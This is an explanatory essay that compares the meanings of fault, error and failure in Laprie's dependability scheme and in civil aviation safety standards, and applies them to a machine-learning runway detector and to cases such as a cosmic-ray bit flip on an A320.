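# Fault, error and failure: Laprie's definitions, the safety standards' definitions, and their use for machine learning

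## Systems, safety standards and trained models: the background

Engineers use the words fault, error and failure for the ways a technical system goes wrong. Dependable computing, civil aviation, the car industry and machine learning each use them in different senses, which conflict when people from these fields work on the same system.

An airliner is descending towards a runway in clear daylight, three kilometres out and properly lined up. A camera feeds images to a neural network, which should draw a box around the runway. Other software uses the box to calculate the aircraft's position. For several seconds the network returns no box, although the runway is in plain view. No part on board has broken, but the landing software has lost its position estimate.

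Engineers in different fields use different words for the missing box, its cause and the lost position. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) counts a runway without a matching box as a "false negative", which most people in machine learning would call a prediction error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) refers to "faulty model outputs" when a similar network gets the runway wrong. For an engineer who follows Jean-Claude Laprie, a French specialist in dependable computing, the missing box is a "failure" of the detector, and whatever caused it is a "fault". Civil aviation engineers use "error" for a mistake somebody made in the requirements, design or implementation, and "fault" for the appearance of that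 mistake in the equipment. They would probably call the missing box a fault and keep "failure" for an occurrence after which the equipment no longer works as intended. The IEEE's software glossary uses "error" where Laprie uses "fault", as *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) points out.

So "error" alone can mean the wrong output, a human mistake far upstream of it or, for Laprie, a bad state somewhere in between.

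Specialists from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian aviation authorities met from 2022 to 2025 to agree on how to treat design mistakes in critical aircraft systems. In the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, they listed inconsistent terminology among the main obstacles to clear discussion. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, also found that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards and domains. A translation table would clear up much of this confusion, but it would not settle what a failure is measured against, what the fault in a trained network is, or whether such a network can have a failure rate.

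### The runway detector

The scenario is invented, but the equipment resembles what aerospace researchers build. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system with three stages. An object detector puts a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. A corner-finding stage locates the runway's corners and edges in the crop, and a pose-estimation stage calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from them. Without a box, the later stages have no input.

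Zouzou and colleagues explain that the network in a detector of this kind can produce thousands of candidate boxes for one image, each with a confidence score. A filter removes overlapping boxes and then discards every box whose score is below a threshold. Suppose that in the missed approach the network produced a good box around the runway with a score of 0.42, and that the threshold was 0.5. The filter would have discarded that box, so the detector would not have output it.

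### Systems and what they deliver

Laprie's school supplies the most general vocabulary for describing such equipment. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, which may be hardware, software, people or the physical world. Those other entities are the system's environment, and the boundary is where the system and its environment meet. A system consists of components, each of which is itself a system. The subdivision stops at components whose internal structure cannot be discerned or is not of interest.

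A system's function is what its makers intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that intention. The system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be a person or another machine. The runway detector's user is the corner-finding stage, which receives the final list of boxes. That list is part of the detector's external state. The discarded box with its score of 0.42 is part of the internal state, which no user perceives.

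Widening the system boundary changes the labels. For the autopilot, the system is the whole landing pipeline, its service is a stream of position estimates, and the list of boxes is internal. An engineer therefore has to specify the system before deciding whether the missing box is an internal or an external deviation.

The function matters just as much, as LARD 2.0 illustrates. Bougacha and colleagues want their detector to find runways that the aircraft is approaching, so they set limits, including a distance of 280 to 6,000 metres before the start of the runway, an angle of no more than three degrees to either side, and good weather. They also labelled a band of runways just outside these limits. A detector trained only on runways inside the limits still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in that band. The strict scoring rule counts those extra boxes as false alarms, but a relaxed rule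 that the researchers added can accept them as correct. Whether the same box on the same image counts as a false alarm therefore depends on what the detector is meant to do.

### What a safety assessment does

Before an airliner type can enter service, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that its systems are safe enough. In the Federal Register (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes a system safety assessment as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems meet their safety requirements. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out one acceptable way to do it.

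Engineers start by listing the system's functions and asking what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. Each answer is a "failure condition", aviation's term for an effect on the aircraft and the people in or around it. The list can be short even for a large program. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, for which the list is false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. A runway detector would have a similar list: a missing box, a box where there is no runway, and a box in the wrong place.

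The engineers next rate the severity of each failure condition as no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Catastrophic means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The more severe the condition, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's guideline is an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less for a major condition, 10⁻⁷ or less for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ or less for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic condition also must not result from any single failure, in the aviation sense of the word. The engineers then trace possible causes through the proposed design, and later analyze the finished design to check that it meets the requirements.

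For the runway detector, the severity of a failure depends almost entirely on how the detector is used. If the pilots are landing by eye and use the camera system as a cross-check, a missing box has little effect. If the autopilot is steering by the detector's output close to the ground with no backup, the same missing box could be catastrophic.

The FAA traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ for each. The figure is a budget based on round numbers, and the FAA does not treat it as a forecast of accident rates.

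### Parts that break and designs that are wrong

These probabilities suit parts that wear out. Nobody can predict when a particular camera will stop working, but a large number of cameras will stop at a fairly steady rate after early defects have shown up and before the cameras get old. The FAA asks for that steady rate in its calculations. If a camera stops working once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft carries two independent ones, the chance of losing both in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers call such breakdowns random hardware failures, and a second copy is an excellent defence against them.

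A second copy does not protect against a mistake in the design, because two computers running the same program will both fail on the same input. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. The standards' term for this is "systematic failure". Such a failure has a definite cause and recurs whenever the same conditions do, until somebody changes the design or the process behind it.

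A manufacturer can show that the design of a simple device contains no serious mistakes by testing everything the device does. A complex device has too many states to list, let alone test, so the FAA accepts development assurance, meaning planned work on requirements, reviews and tests that gives confidence that mistakes were found and corrected. The worse the possible effects of a mistake, the more rigorous this work has to be. Development assurance gives a degree of confidence in the design but no rate per hour.

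### The standards

Much of the comparison turns on five documents, each with its own purpose:

- SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), also numbered ED-135, covers the safety assessment of civil aircraft, their systems and their equipment.
- SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), also numbered ED-79B, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including the checks that requirements are right and that the design meets them.
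- DO-178C, also numbered ED-12C, covers the development of airborne software.
- IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems in industry generally.
- ISO 26262 does the same job for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), it requires engineers to analyse how faults lead to failures that may cause harm.

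Some aviation standards have two numbers because two bodies publish them. SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly prepared the document that SAE publishes as ARP4761A and EUROCAE as ED-135. Both issued it on 20 December 2023; the announcement of EUROCAE's *ED-135* (2023) confirms the European date. The first version, SAE International's *ARP4761 Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (1996), had 331 pages, and the revision has 692. Neither ARP document is law. The FAA recognises the methods as valid but lets manufacturers propose others.

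### What a trained model is

All these procedures grew up around equipment whose behaviour somebody had designed in detail, but a trained model is made differently. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes the kind of trained model most relevant to certification. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input x with the right answer u. For the runway detector, x is an image and u is the position of the runway in it. The developers choose a function h_θ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers θ, the parameters, of which a neural network may have millions. Training is a search for parameter values that bring h_θ(x) close to u across the examples, as measured by a "loss" that grows as the answers get worse. The developers freeze the parameters before the system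 enters service, so in flight the detector applies the same calculation to each new image, learning nothing further.

In this process, examples rather than a written description define what a runway looks like, so they are a large part of the design. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released a first public collection for the task, made up mostly of synthetic images with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. Its successor has about 110,000 synthetic images from five sources, covering 260 airports. Bougacha and colleagues kept half of the airports out of training, so that a detector's test score would measure its performance on runways that were not in its training data.

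They also trained one detector on images from a single flight simulator, X-Plane. It detected runways well in X-Plane images but poorly in images from other sources. The problem came from what the training images had in common, not from broken hardware. A frozen detector is like a flawed program in that two copies given the same image will miss the same runway. Yet developers grade it by the proportion of test runways it finds, which is much more like a camera's reliability figure.

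In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues adopted Laprie's sense of "fault", added footnotes wherever "error" had its machine-learning meaning, and used "fault" and "error" interchangeably where the chain of causes was not the topic. Comparing the vocabularies requires a stricter rule. From here on, fault, error and failure without a qualifier have Laprie's senses: a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, an error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Any other sense gets a label, such as "aviation error" for a mistake in a design or "prediction error" for the gap between a model's output and the true value.

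## Laprie's account: fault, then error, then failure

Laprie's definitions took more than twenty years to reach their fullest form. In 1980 two groups working on fault-tolerant computing, one from the engineering society IEEE and one from the international federation IFIP, set up a joint committee on concepts and terminology. Researchers presented seven position papers at a conference in 1982. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* lists him and Avižienis among the authors. Laprie synthesized the papers in 1985 and expanded the synthesis into a book in 1992. In *Dependability*, Laprie (1992) described the aim as "clear and widely acceptable definitions for some basic concepts".

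The book's English text was only 34 pages long, with an eight-page glossary and translations into French, German, Italian and Japanese. The book also added security and deliberate attacks to the scheme. Laprie, Avižienis and Brian Randell wrote the much more detailed 2004 paper with Carl Landwehr, who had earlier published a taxonomy of security flaws in programs.

Avižienis and colleagues wrote that "words are only of interest because they unequivocally label concepts". They chose their three labels to fit phrases that engineers already used: fault tolerance and fault diagnosis, error detection and error correction, and failure rate. Aviation engineers put "error" before "fault", but this would be an objection to the scheme only if their words labelled better concepts.

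### The definitions, starting from the end

Laprie's school defines a fault by the error it causes and an error by the failure it may lead to, so it is easiest to begin with failure. A service is correct when it implements the system's function, and a failure is the transition from correct to incorrect service. An outage is the period after a failure when the system delivers incorrect service or none, and it lasts until correct service returns. Service is judged against the system's function, so a system can fail while fully meeting its written specification.

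An error can be anywhere in the system's total state, which covers computation, communication, stored information, interconnection and physical condition. A wrong number in memory can be an error, and so can a control surface in the wrong position.

Laprie defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. He uses both adjectives because somebody has to decide what the cause was, or at least propose one.

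### From a dormant fault to a failure

A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. A dormant fault becomes active when a component receives an input that triggers it. Avižienis and colleagues call this input the activation pattern. Most internal faults are dormant most of the time and switch between the two states as inputs change.

A computation can turn one error into others, a process called internal propagation. For example, a wrong intermediate result used in a later formula produces a second wrong result. If one of these errors reaches the service interface, where the component outputs its results, the delivered service becomes incorrect and the component has failed.

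The chain then starts again one level up. If component A serves component B, A's failure is an external fault for B, and the wrong output carries an error into B. When the runway detector delivers no box, for example, the detector has failed, and the corner-finding stage has an external fault to cope with. A's failure is also a fault in any larger system that contains A. Engineers can therefore write the sequence as a loop:

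fault → (activation) → error → (propagation) → failure → (causation) → fault → …

A failure can also put a fault into a system that is still being built, as when a development tool fails and leaves a fault in the finished program.

### A programmer's mistake

Suppose a heating controller has a routine that averages the readings from four temperature sensors. The routine should divide the total by the number of sensors that returned a reading, but the programmer assumes that all four always will and writes code that divides by four.

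Avižienis, Laprie and Randell's *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* starts a case of this kind with the programmer's false assumption. That assumption is the programmer's error, and writing the wrong instruction is the programmer's failure. The wrong instruction is then a fault in the program, and it stays dormant as long as all four sensors work, perhaps for years.

One of the four sensors drops out. The other three each read 20 degrees, so the average should be 20. The routine divides their total, 60, by four instead of three and gets 15. That value in its working memory is an error. When the routine passes 15 to the rest of the controller, the routine has failed.

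For an engineer responsible for the whole controller, the routine is a component. Its failure is a fault inside the controller, and the 15 that the controller has now stored is an error. The controller then compares this 15 with its target of 19, and it fails only when it lights the boiler in a room that is already warm enough.

### Errors that never cause a failure

The error need not have led to a failure. If the missing sensor had come back before the controller next checked the temperature, a new average of 20 would have overwritten the 15. In summer, with the heating switched off, the controller would have stored the 15 and never used it. In both cases the fault would have been active and an error would have existed, but the controller would still have delivered correct service.

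Redundancy is the other thing that keeps an error from becoming a failure. Designers often add it on purpose, for example by fitting a separate thermostat that switches the boiler off when the room is warm. Avižienis and colleagues point out that redundancy can also be unintentional, because it is hard to build a system without any. For example, a second check that somebody wrote for another reason may catch the bad value.

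Errors that disappear are good for users but make faults harder to detect by testing. A test can run the faulty line, produce an error and still pass because the program's state becomes correct again before the test checks it. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults*, call this "failed error propagation". A test can also miss an error by checking the program at a point where the incorrect state is not accessible. A correct output is therefore weaker evidence of fault-free code than it seems.

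### A flipped bit

The second case is real, although its details are not settled. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose suddenly dropped. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of US accident records, lists an altitude loss of about 100 feet and minor injuries to four flight attendants and 18 passengers. The autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds, according to the French investigation agency BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

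The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except radiation, as the solar data centre SIDC reports in *Single Event Upset*. A single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a memory cell or processor register. The US investigation was still open when Daniels (2026) reviewed the case in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, so the chain below is the probable one.

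At the level of the computer, the particle was an external fault and the flipped bit was an error. The error spread through the calculation to the output, and the computer failed when it sent a wrong command to the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose. At the level of the aircraft, the computer's failure was a fault. The resulting elevator position was an error in the aircraft's physical state, and the aircraft failed when it pitched down.

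Daniels, who has written avionics software, suspects that bits flip quite often at cruising altitude and that most systems cope. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault, such as a particle strike, can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which they define as an internal fault that lets the external one in. Here the vulnerability was probably in a recent software version, since Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous one. Daniels guesses that the new version had added functions that no other channel cross-checked. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to SIDC.

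Nobody can prevent cosmic rays, so the repair had to address the internal fault. The external fault is still disputed. Airbus (2025) attributed the risk to "intense solar radiation", and ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025) urged aviation authorities to ensure that space-weather warnings reach flight planning. But SIDC found no solar particle storm that day and thinks a stray cosmic ray is more likely. If so, a space-weather warning would not have helped this flight, but the software change would have.

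A very similar failure had a different origin. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. One of its three air data units had sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight-control software failed to filter out two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart and ordered the nose down. SIDC notes that the Australian investigators thought a flipped bit extremely unlikely. In Laprie's terms, the air data unit's failure was an external fault for the flight-control computers, and a design limitation in their software was the vulnerability.

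### Sorting faults

A wrong divisor and a cosmic ray are both faults, but they have little else in common. To distinguish such faults, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats* classifies every fault from eight viewpoints, each with two classes.

| Viewpoint | Classes | The wrong divisor | The particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase in which it arises | Development or operational | Development | Operational |
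| System boundary | Internal or external | Internal | External |
| Cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made | Natural |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software | Hardware |
| Objective | Malicious or non-malicious | Non-malicious | Does not apply |
| Intent | Deliberate or non-deliberate | Non-deliberate | Does not apply |
| Capability | Accidental or due to incompetence | Probably accidental | Does not apply |
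| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent | Transient |

Eight two-way choices give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but most make no sense. A cosmic ray, for example, has no objective, intent or level of skill. Avižienis and colleagues identified 31 likely combinations and allowed that there could be more. They sorted the 31 into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults (which affect hardware) and interaction faults (which come from outside during use). A fault caused by a cosmic ray belongs to the last two groups.

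The list grew over time. Laprie's versions from the 1990s had five viewpoints and 17 classes, according to *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016). The 2004 version added capability as a criterion, which separates accidental mistakes from those made by people who lacked the skill for the job. The criterion also applies to organisations. The 2004 paper's example is an American project that wasted $1.5 billion trying to replace ageing air traffic control systems. Avižienis and colleagues accept that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether a particular fault was due to incompetence.

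Intent is hard to classify for a different reason. Developers sometimes make a choice on purpose, to save money or keep a program fast, without meaning any harm or seeing that the choice is a fault. They often find out only when the system fails.

Malicious faults follow the same chain as accidental ones. A logic bomb is code that a programmer plants to do damage later. It lies dormant until, for example, a certain date, then produces an error such as a storage overflow, and the service slows down or stops. An intrusion attempt comes from outside and needs a vulnerability to succeed. A common vulnerability is a missing check on whether incoming data will fit in the memory set aside for it. The programmer left out the check by mistake, which is a non-malicious fault, and the intrusion attempt is the malicious external fault that exploits it.

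Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to physical interference that enters a system where shielding is missing. They also mention an attacker who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that can be used to break the software's security. Under their scheme for classifying faults, this is an external, human-made, malicious hardware fault, and it would be hard to say whether a security team or a hardware team should handle it. A large part of the 2004 paper's purpose was to give both teams a shared vocabulary.

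### The ways a service can fail

Failures have their own classification, from four viewpoints. The first is what is wrong with the service. The averaging routine has a content failure if it returns 15 instead of 20, and a timing failure if it returns 20 too late to be of use. When both content and timing are wrong, the service may halt or become erratic, as when a component sends meaningless messages.

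Failures also differ in whether the system warns the user. The heating routine gave no warning, so its failure was unsignalled. A warning mechanism can also fail, either by not signalling a failure or by raising a false alarm.

Consistency matters when a component has more than one user. If a wall display receives 20 from the routine while the boiler control receives 15, the failure is inconsistent, which engineers usually call Byzantine.

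Finally, failures differ in the severity of their consequences. They range from minor failures, whose harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is greater by orders of magnitude. Designers usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity, much as the FAA does for failure conditions.

Designers can use these distinctions to choose how a system fails. A fail-silent component stops sending output when it goes wrong, and a fail-safe system has, to an acceptable extent, only minor failures. For the heating controller, an averaging routine that returned nothing would probably be better than one that returned a plausible wrong number.

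A system that fails occasionally may still deserve trust. Avižienis and colleagues say a system has a "dependability failure" only when its service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. One needless hour of heating would hardly qualify. Somebody has to set the acceptable limits in advance, and they will differ between a boiler and an airliner.

### Remedies for faults and errors

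The three terms are useful largely because each calls for different work. Engineers try to prevent faults through design rules, suitable programming languages, shielding and training. They then try to remove the faults that remain. A review, or a test with one sensor unplugged, would have exposed the division by four. After correcting a fault, they test again in case the correction introduced new ones.

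Some faults will remain, and some, such as cosmic rays, cannot be removed. The next step is to detect errors and deal with them before they reach the user. Avižienis and colleagues describe three ways to deal with a detected error in their earlier report. A system can roll back to a state it saved before the error, move forward to a new state without the error, or use spare information to work out the right value.

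The Airbus A380's landing gear software, which Daniels helped write, worked in the last of these ways. The programmers kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. The main protection was redundant hardware. Airliners typically also have error-correcting memory, but Daniels notes that it does not cover the processor's registers and cache.

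Even after a system deals with an error, the same fault can produce another, so a fault-tolerant system also tries to locate the fault, isolate the faulty component and switch to a spare. These measures are meant to avoid failures even when faults are present, which is what Laprie's school means by "fault tolerance". Engineers also estimate how many faults remain and what they are likely to do, which is called fault forecasting.

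The right defence depends heavily on the class of fault. Three identical channels with a vote between them cope well with the particle, because it corrupts one channel and the other two outvote it. Identical channels don't help against a design fault like the wrong divisor, so the channels need separate designs. Avižienis and colleagues quote an early version of this idea from Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that independent calculations are a more decisive check if they use different methods.

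A large class of software faults falls between these two. Only a rare combination of inputs and internal states activates them. Avižienis and colleagues call these faults elusive and believe they make up most of the faults left in large, complex programs. They are hard to reproduce and so hard to remove, but going back to a saved state and trying again often works, presumably because the rare combination does not recur.

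### For and against the scheme

The best argument for Laprie's scheme is that it separates things people often confuse. Mozilla's *Bugs, defects, infections and failures* criticises programmers' use of both "bug" and "error" for incorrect code, incorrect program states and visibly incorrect behaviour. It recommends the terms in Andreas Zeller's book *Why Programs Fail*: a defect in the code causes an infection in the program's state, which may show up as a failure. These are Laprie's three stages under other names, which suggests that the division reflects how programs go wrong and depends little on one committee's preferences.

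Laprie's account also covers more than Zeller's, whose defects are pieces of code that programmers create. Laprie's faults include cosmic rays, intruders, worn-out parts and badly written manuals, and the chain works at any scale from a logic gate to a network with human operators. An investigator can trace one accident from a particle through a computer to an injured passenger in the same terms. A narrower scheme probably couldn't do this for equipment that mixes hardware, software and people.

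The scheme has been less widely used outside its own field. Laprie described the terminology as widely accepted by the international community and pointed to the conferences on dependable computing. *The landscape of software failure cause models*, a survey of 156 publications, found that it played only a secondary role in newer research on software. Of the 43 publications that named an existing terminology as their basis, more used Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme for sorting defects found during software development, than any other. The survey suggests that this is because software researchers want finer distinctions among mistakes in code.

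One objection is that the search for causes has no natural end. The wrong divisor caused the 15, but the programmer's assumption caused the wrong divisor, and perhaps a rushed schedule caused the assumption. Avižienis and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote that "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion". Where to stop depends on who is asking. A repair shop, a developer and a semiconductor physicist will stop at different places, and each can stop at the cause they can do something about.

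Another reply, from *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, is that a programmer can repeat a program, change one circumstance and see whether the effect goes away. Historians can argue forever about the true cause of an event because they can't run history again. Such experiments rule out many bad guesses, but they don't always leave a single answer. The 15 disappears if the four is changed to the number of sensors that answered, but it also disappears if the missing sensor is plugged back in. Both matter, and somebody still has to decide which of them to call the fault.

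Where an investigator stops tracing causes can change the statistics. *Dependability and its Threats* attributes 40 to 50 per cent of failures in large controlled systems, such as commercial aircraft and telephone networks, to mistakes that people make while operating or maintaining them, but adds in a note that deeper analysis can often trace these mistakes to development faults. An investigator who stops at the pilot would produce different figures from one who traces the same accidents to a confusing cockpit display. This does not refute the scheme, since "adjudged" already means that identifying a fault involves judgement, but a count of faults means little unless the rule for where to stop is reported with it.

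The other objection is that "fault" covers too much. *The landscape of software failure cause models* observes that Laprie's term includes both defects inside a system and harmful influences from outside it. The survey therefore defines a software fault more narrowly, as a minimal set of deviations from correct code that can trigger an error when the code runs. It calls the circumstances in which this happens "fault activation conditions", which depend only on the system's internal state. In the heating controller, the division by four would be the fault, and a missing value among the stored readings would be the activation condition.

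Naming the activation conditions separately makes a gap in the research easier to see. Of the 156 publications, 123 modelled faults, mostly in source code, and few dealt with what activates them. Laprie's scheme has an equivalent, the activation pattern, but it is easy to overlook as one step in the chain.

Laprie's defenders can answer that the scheme already separates internal from external faults, and that the idea of a vulnerability explains how the two combine. They can also point to the A320, where the narrower definition would still call the gap in the software a fault but would leave the particle without a name, although engineers have to design against it. The broad word seems worth keeping for airborne equipment, if people specify "internal" or "external" when discussing both. The narrower definition also requires a correct version to compare the faulty code with, and nobody has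 one for the millions of parameters in a trained network.

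## The civil aviation account: error, then fault, then failure

In civil aviation, somebody's mistake is an aviation error, which may appear as an aviation fault and lead to an aviation failure. Laprie puts fault before error, so an engineer who moves between the two fields has to swap "fault" and "error", and even then the terms match only approximately.

### The FAA's definitions

The FAA's current definitions are in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B), issued on 30 August 2024. The circular explains how manufacturers can comply with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a new FAA rule for large airliners that took effect that September. Almost all the organisations that commented on the draft rule asked the FAA to bring it closer to the requirements of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the FAA did so. Differences between the two sets of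 requirements cost manufacturers time and money when they seek approval from both agencies.

Under the FAA's definition of "error", flight crew and maintenance staff make an error when they do something wrong or leave out something they should have done. Developers make a "development error" when they get a requirement, a design or its implementation wrong.

A "failure" is an occurrence that stops a component, part or element from functioning as intended. It may be a loss of function, as when an aircraft's flaps will not move, or a malfunction, as when they move without a command. According to a note to the definition, an error can lead to a failure or change the effects of one, but does not itself count as a failure.

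That note matters legally because, under the airliner rule, no single aviation failure may result in a catastrophic failure condition. If a mistake counted as an aviation failure, one undiscovered mistake with catastrophic potential would put an aircraft in breach of the rule, and no manufacturer of a complex aircraft could rule out such a mistake.

A "failure condition" is an effect on the aircraft and people that one or more aviation failures or errors cause or contribute to. Engineers who assess a failure condition also consider the phase of flight, adverse conditions such as bad weather, and events outside the aircraft. The same broken part can therefore contribute to a minor failure condition at cruising altitude and a catastrophic one just above the runway.

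The FAA circular's list of definitions has no entry for "fault", though the circular uses the word in "fault tree" and in the name of an early design rule, the "single fault" criterion. The defined terms go from error to failure to failure condition, and a manufacturer can follow the circular without deciding what a fault is.

### What aviation engineers mean by "fault"

Aviation's definition of a fault comes from the industry's own recommended practices. SAE International sells ARP4754B and ARP4761A, and freely available accounts of their wording are second-hand. The Software Engineering Institute (2016), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes the original ARP4761 of 1996, which defined a fault as "an undesired anomaly in an item or system". According to a note in the 1996 document, its definition of "failure" followed the regulators' wording and differed from the one in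 ARP4754, although the two documents were meant to be used together.

The 2023 revisions may have reworded the definition of "fault". The Certification Management Team's 2025 report on common mode errors is probably the best public guide to current usage, because the team's specialists worked from the revised documents and generally kept the existing definitions. They describe a fault as "the manifestation of an error resulting in an undesired behavior or effect" at the level of an item (a single piece of hardware or software).

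The 1996 definition covers some things that the 2025 description does not. A burnt-out resistor is an undesired anomaly, so it is a fault under the 1996 definition. But if the resistor wore out, it is not a fault in the 2025 sense, because it is not the manifestation of anyone's mistake. "Aviation fault" has the 2025 sense here, because only that sense gives the order error, fault, failure.

Another SAE International standard, AADL, uses Laprie's order. It is a language for modelling the architecture of avionics and other embedded systems. In the AADL definitions that the Software Engineering Institute reproduces, a fault is the root cause of an error, which can result in a failure. *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends AADL to support safety assessments under ARP4761. Half of its authors worked for Collins Aerospace, an avionics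 manufacturer. They attach faults to components and trace how errors propagate through the system. An avionics engineer could easily meet both orders in the same project.

The specialists from the four authorities had found inconsistent terminology a key obstacle to clear discussion, so they agreed on common terms early in their work. They replaced the industry's term "common cause error" with "common mode error". Both terms mean a mistake that affects several elements engineers had considered independent.

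### From a mistake to a failure condition

The four authorities describe how a development error can lead to a failure condition. The error is already in the design when the regulator certifies it. Developers may have introduced it at any level, from the requirements for the whole aircraft down to the logic of one chip, or while turning the requirements at one level into requirements for the next.

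The error has no effect until particular conditions occur, such as a certain internal state, an input, the weather, a crew action, or several of these together. The developers probably did not anticipate these conditions, or they would have dealt with them during testing.

Suppose a programmer makes a counter in the flap software too small, so that it overflows after 200 days of continuous power. The programmer assumed that no airline would leave an aircraft on that long. The undersized counter is a development error. If an airline leaves the power on and the counter overflows, the wrong count is a fault in the software, in the aviation sense.

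The consequences depend on how the software uses the count. If the count only labels entries in a maintenance log, the aviation fault stays local and perhaps nobody notices. If it times the software's commands to the flap motor, the motor may stop, which is an aviation failure. Another part of the system may detect this and switch to a backup, leaving the aircraft unaffected. Without a backup, the aircraft loses the use of its flaps, and that loss is the failure condition whose severity the engineers must assess.

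### Different defences for failures and mistakes

The practical argument for separating aviation errors from aviation failures is that engineers defend against them in different ways and offer regulators different evidence.

The FAA relies on what it calls fail-safe design to deal with failures. Designers have to assume that any single component will fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure that the result is not catastrophic. They then consider further failures on the same flight. Their remedies include backup systems, physical separation, warnings to the crew and limits on how far damage can spread. Since 1982 the FAA has also assigned probabilities to system failures to supplement engineering judgement.

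The 2024 rule tightened these requirements for "latent" failures, which nobody detects when they occur. For example, a backup pump might seize and go unnoticed for weeks because the main pump still works. The earlier American rules did not prevent certification of an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers now have to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight, and make the necessary maintenance tasks mandatory.

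Engineers can estimate how often pumps seize, but not how likely a particular design mistake is. Under the four authorities' guidance, engineers may add development errors to a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure condition, but must not give those errors numerical probabilities.

The authorities call the defences against mistakes error minimization and error tolerance. Minimization is work that makes mistakes less likely to remain in the certified design, mainly through development assurance but also by keeping the design simple. Tolerance is a property of the design itself that reduces the harm from mistakes nobody found, for example through a monitor that catches wrong commands.

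Regulators and manufacturers had repeatedly discussed whether development assurance was enough without error tolerance. The specialists concluded that critical systems need both, because tolerance "provides protection for 'unknowns'". This seems right, because reviews and tests are best at finding mistakes that somebody has thought to look for. For example, no test shorter than 200 days would reveal the undersized counter.

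The FAA's definition of a "single failure" connects the two kinds of defence. It includes any set of aviation failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If one mistake makes two computers stop together, the two stoppages count as a single failure, and they must not cause a catastrophe. A mistake is never itself an aviation failure, but it can make a design violate the single-failure rule.

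In practice the authorities are less strict about aviation errors than about aviation failures. They expect manufacturers to eliminate any single aviation failure that would be catastrophic, but they accept that a complex system cannot tolerate every aviation error. Manufacturers must instead reduce the remaining exposure to such errors as far as practical and justify what is left. The specialists compare this with the treatment of bird strikes and burst tyres, which can also disable several supposedly independent systems at once. Similarly, if an engine breaks up, a fragment may hit another engine, and on some aircraft no layout can prevent this entirely. Regulators can accept such a risk if the design includes all practical precautions. Classifying a problem as an aviation error rather than an aviation failure therefore affects how much risk may remain.

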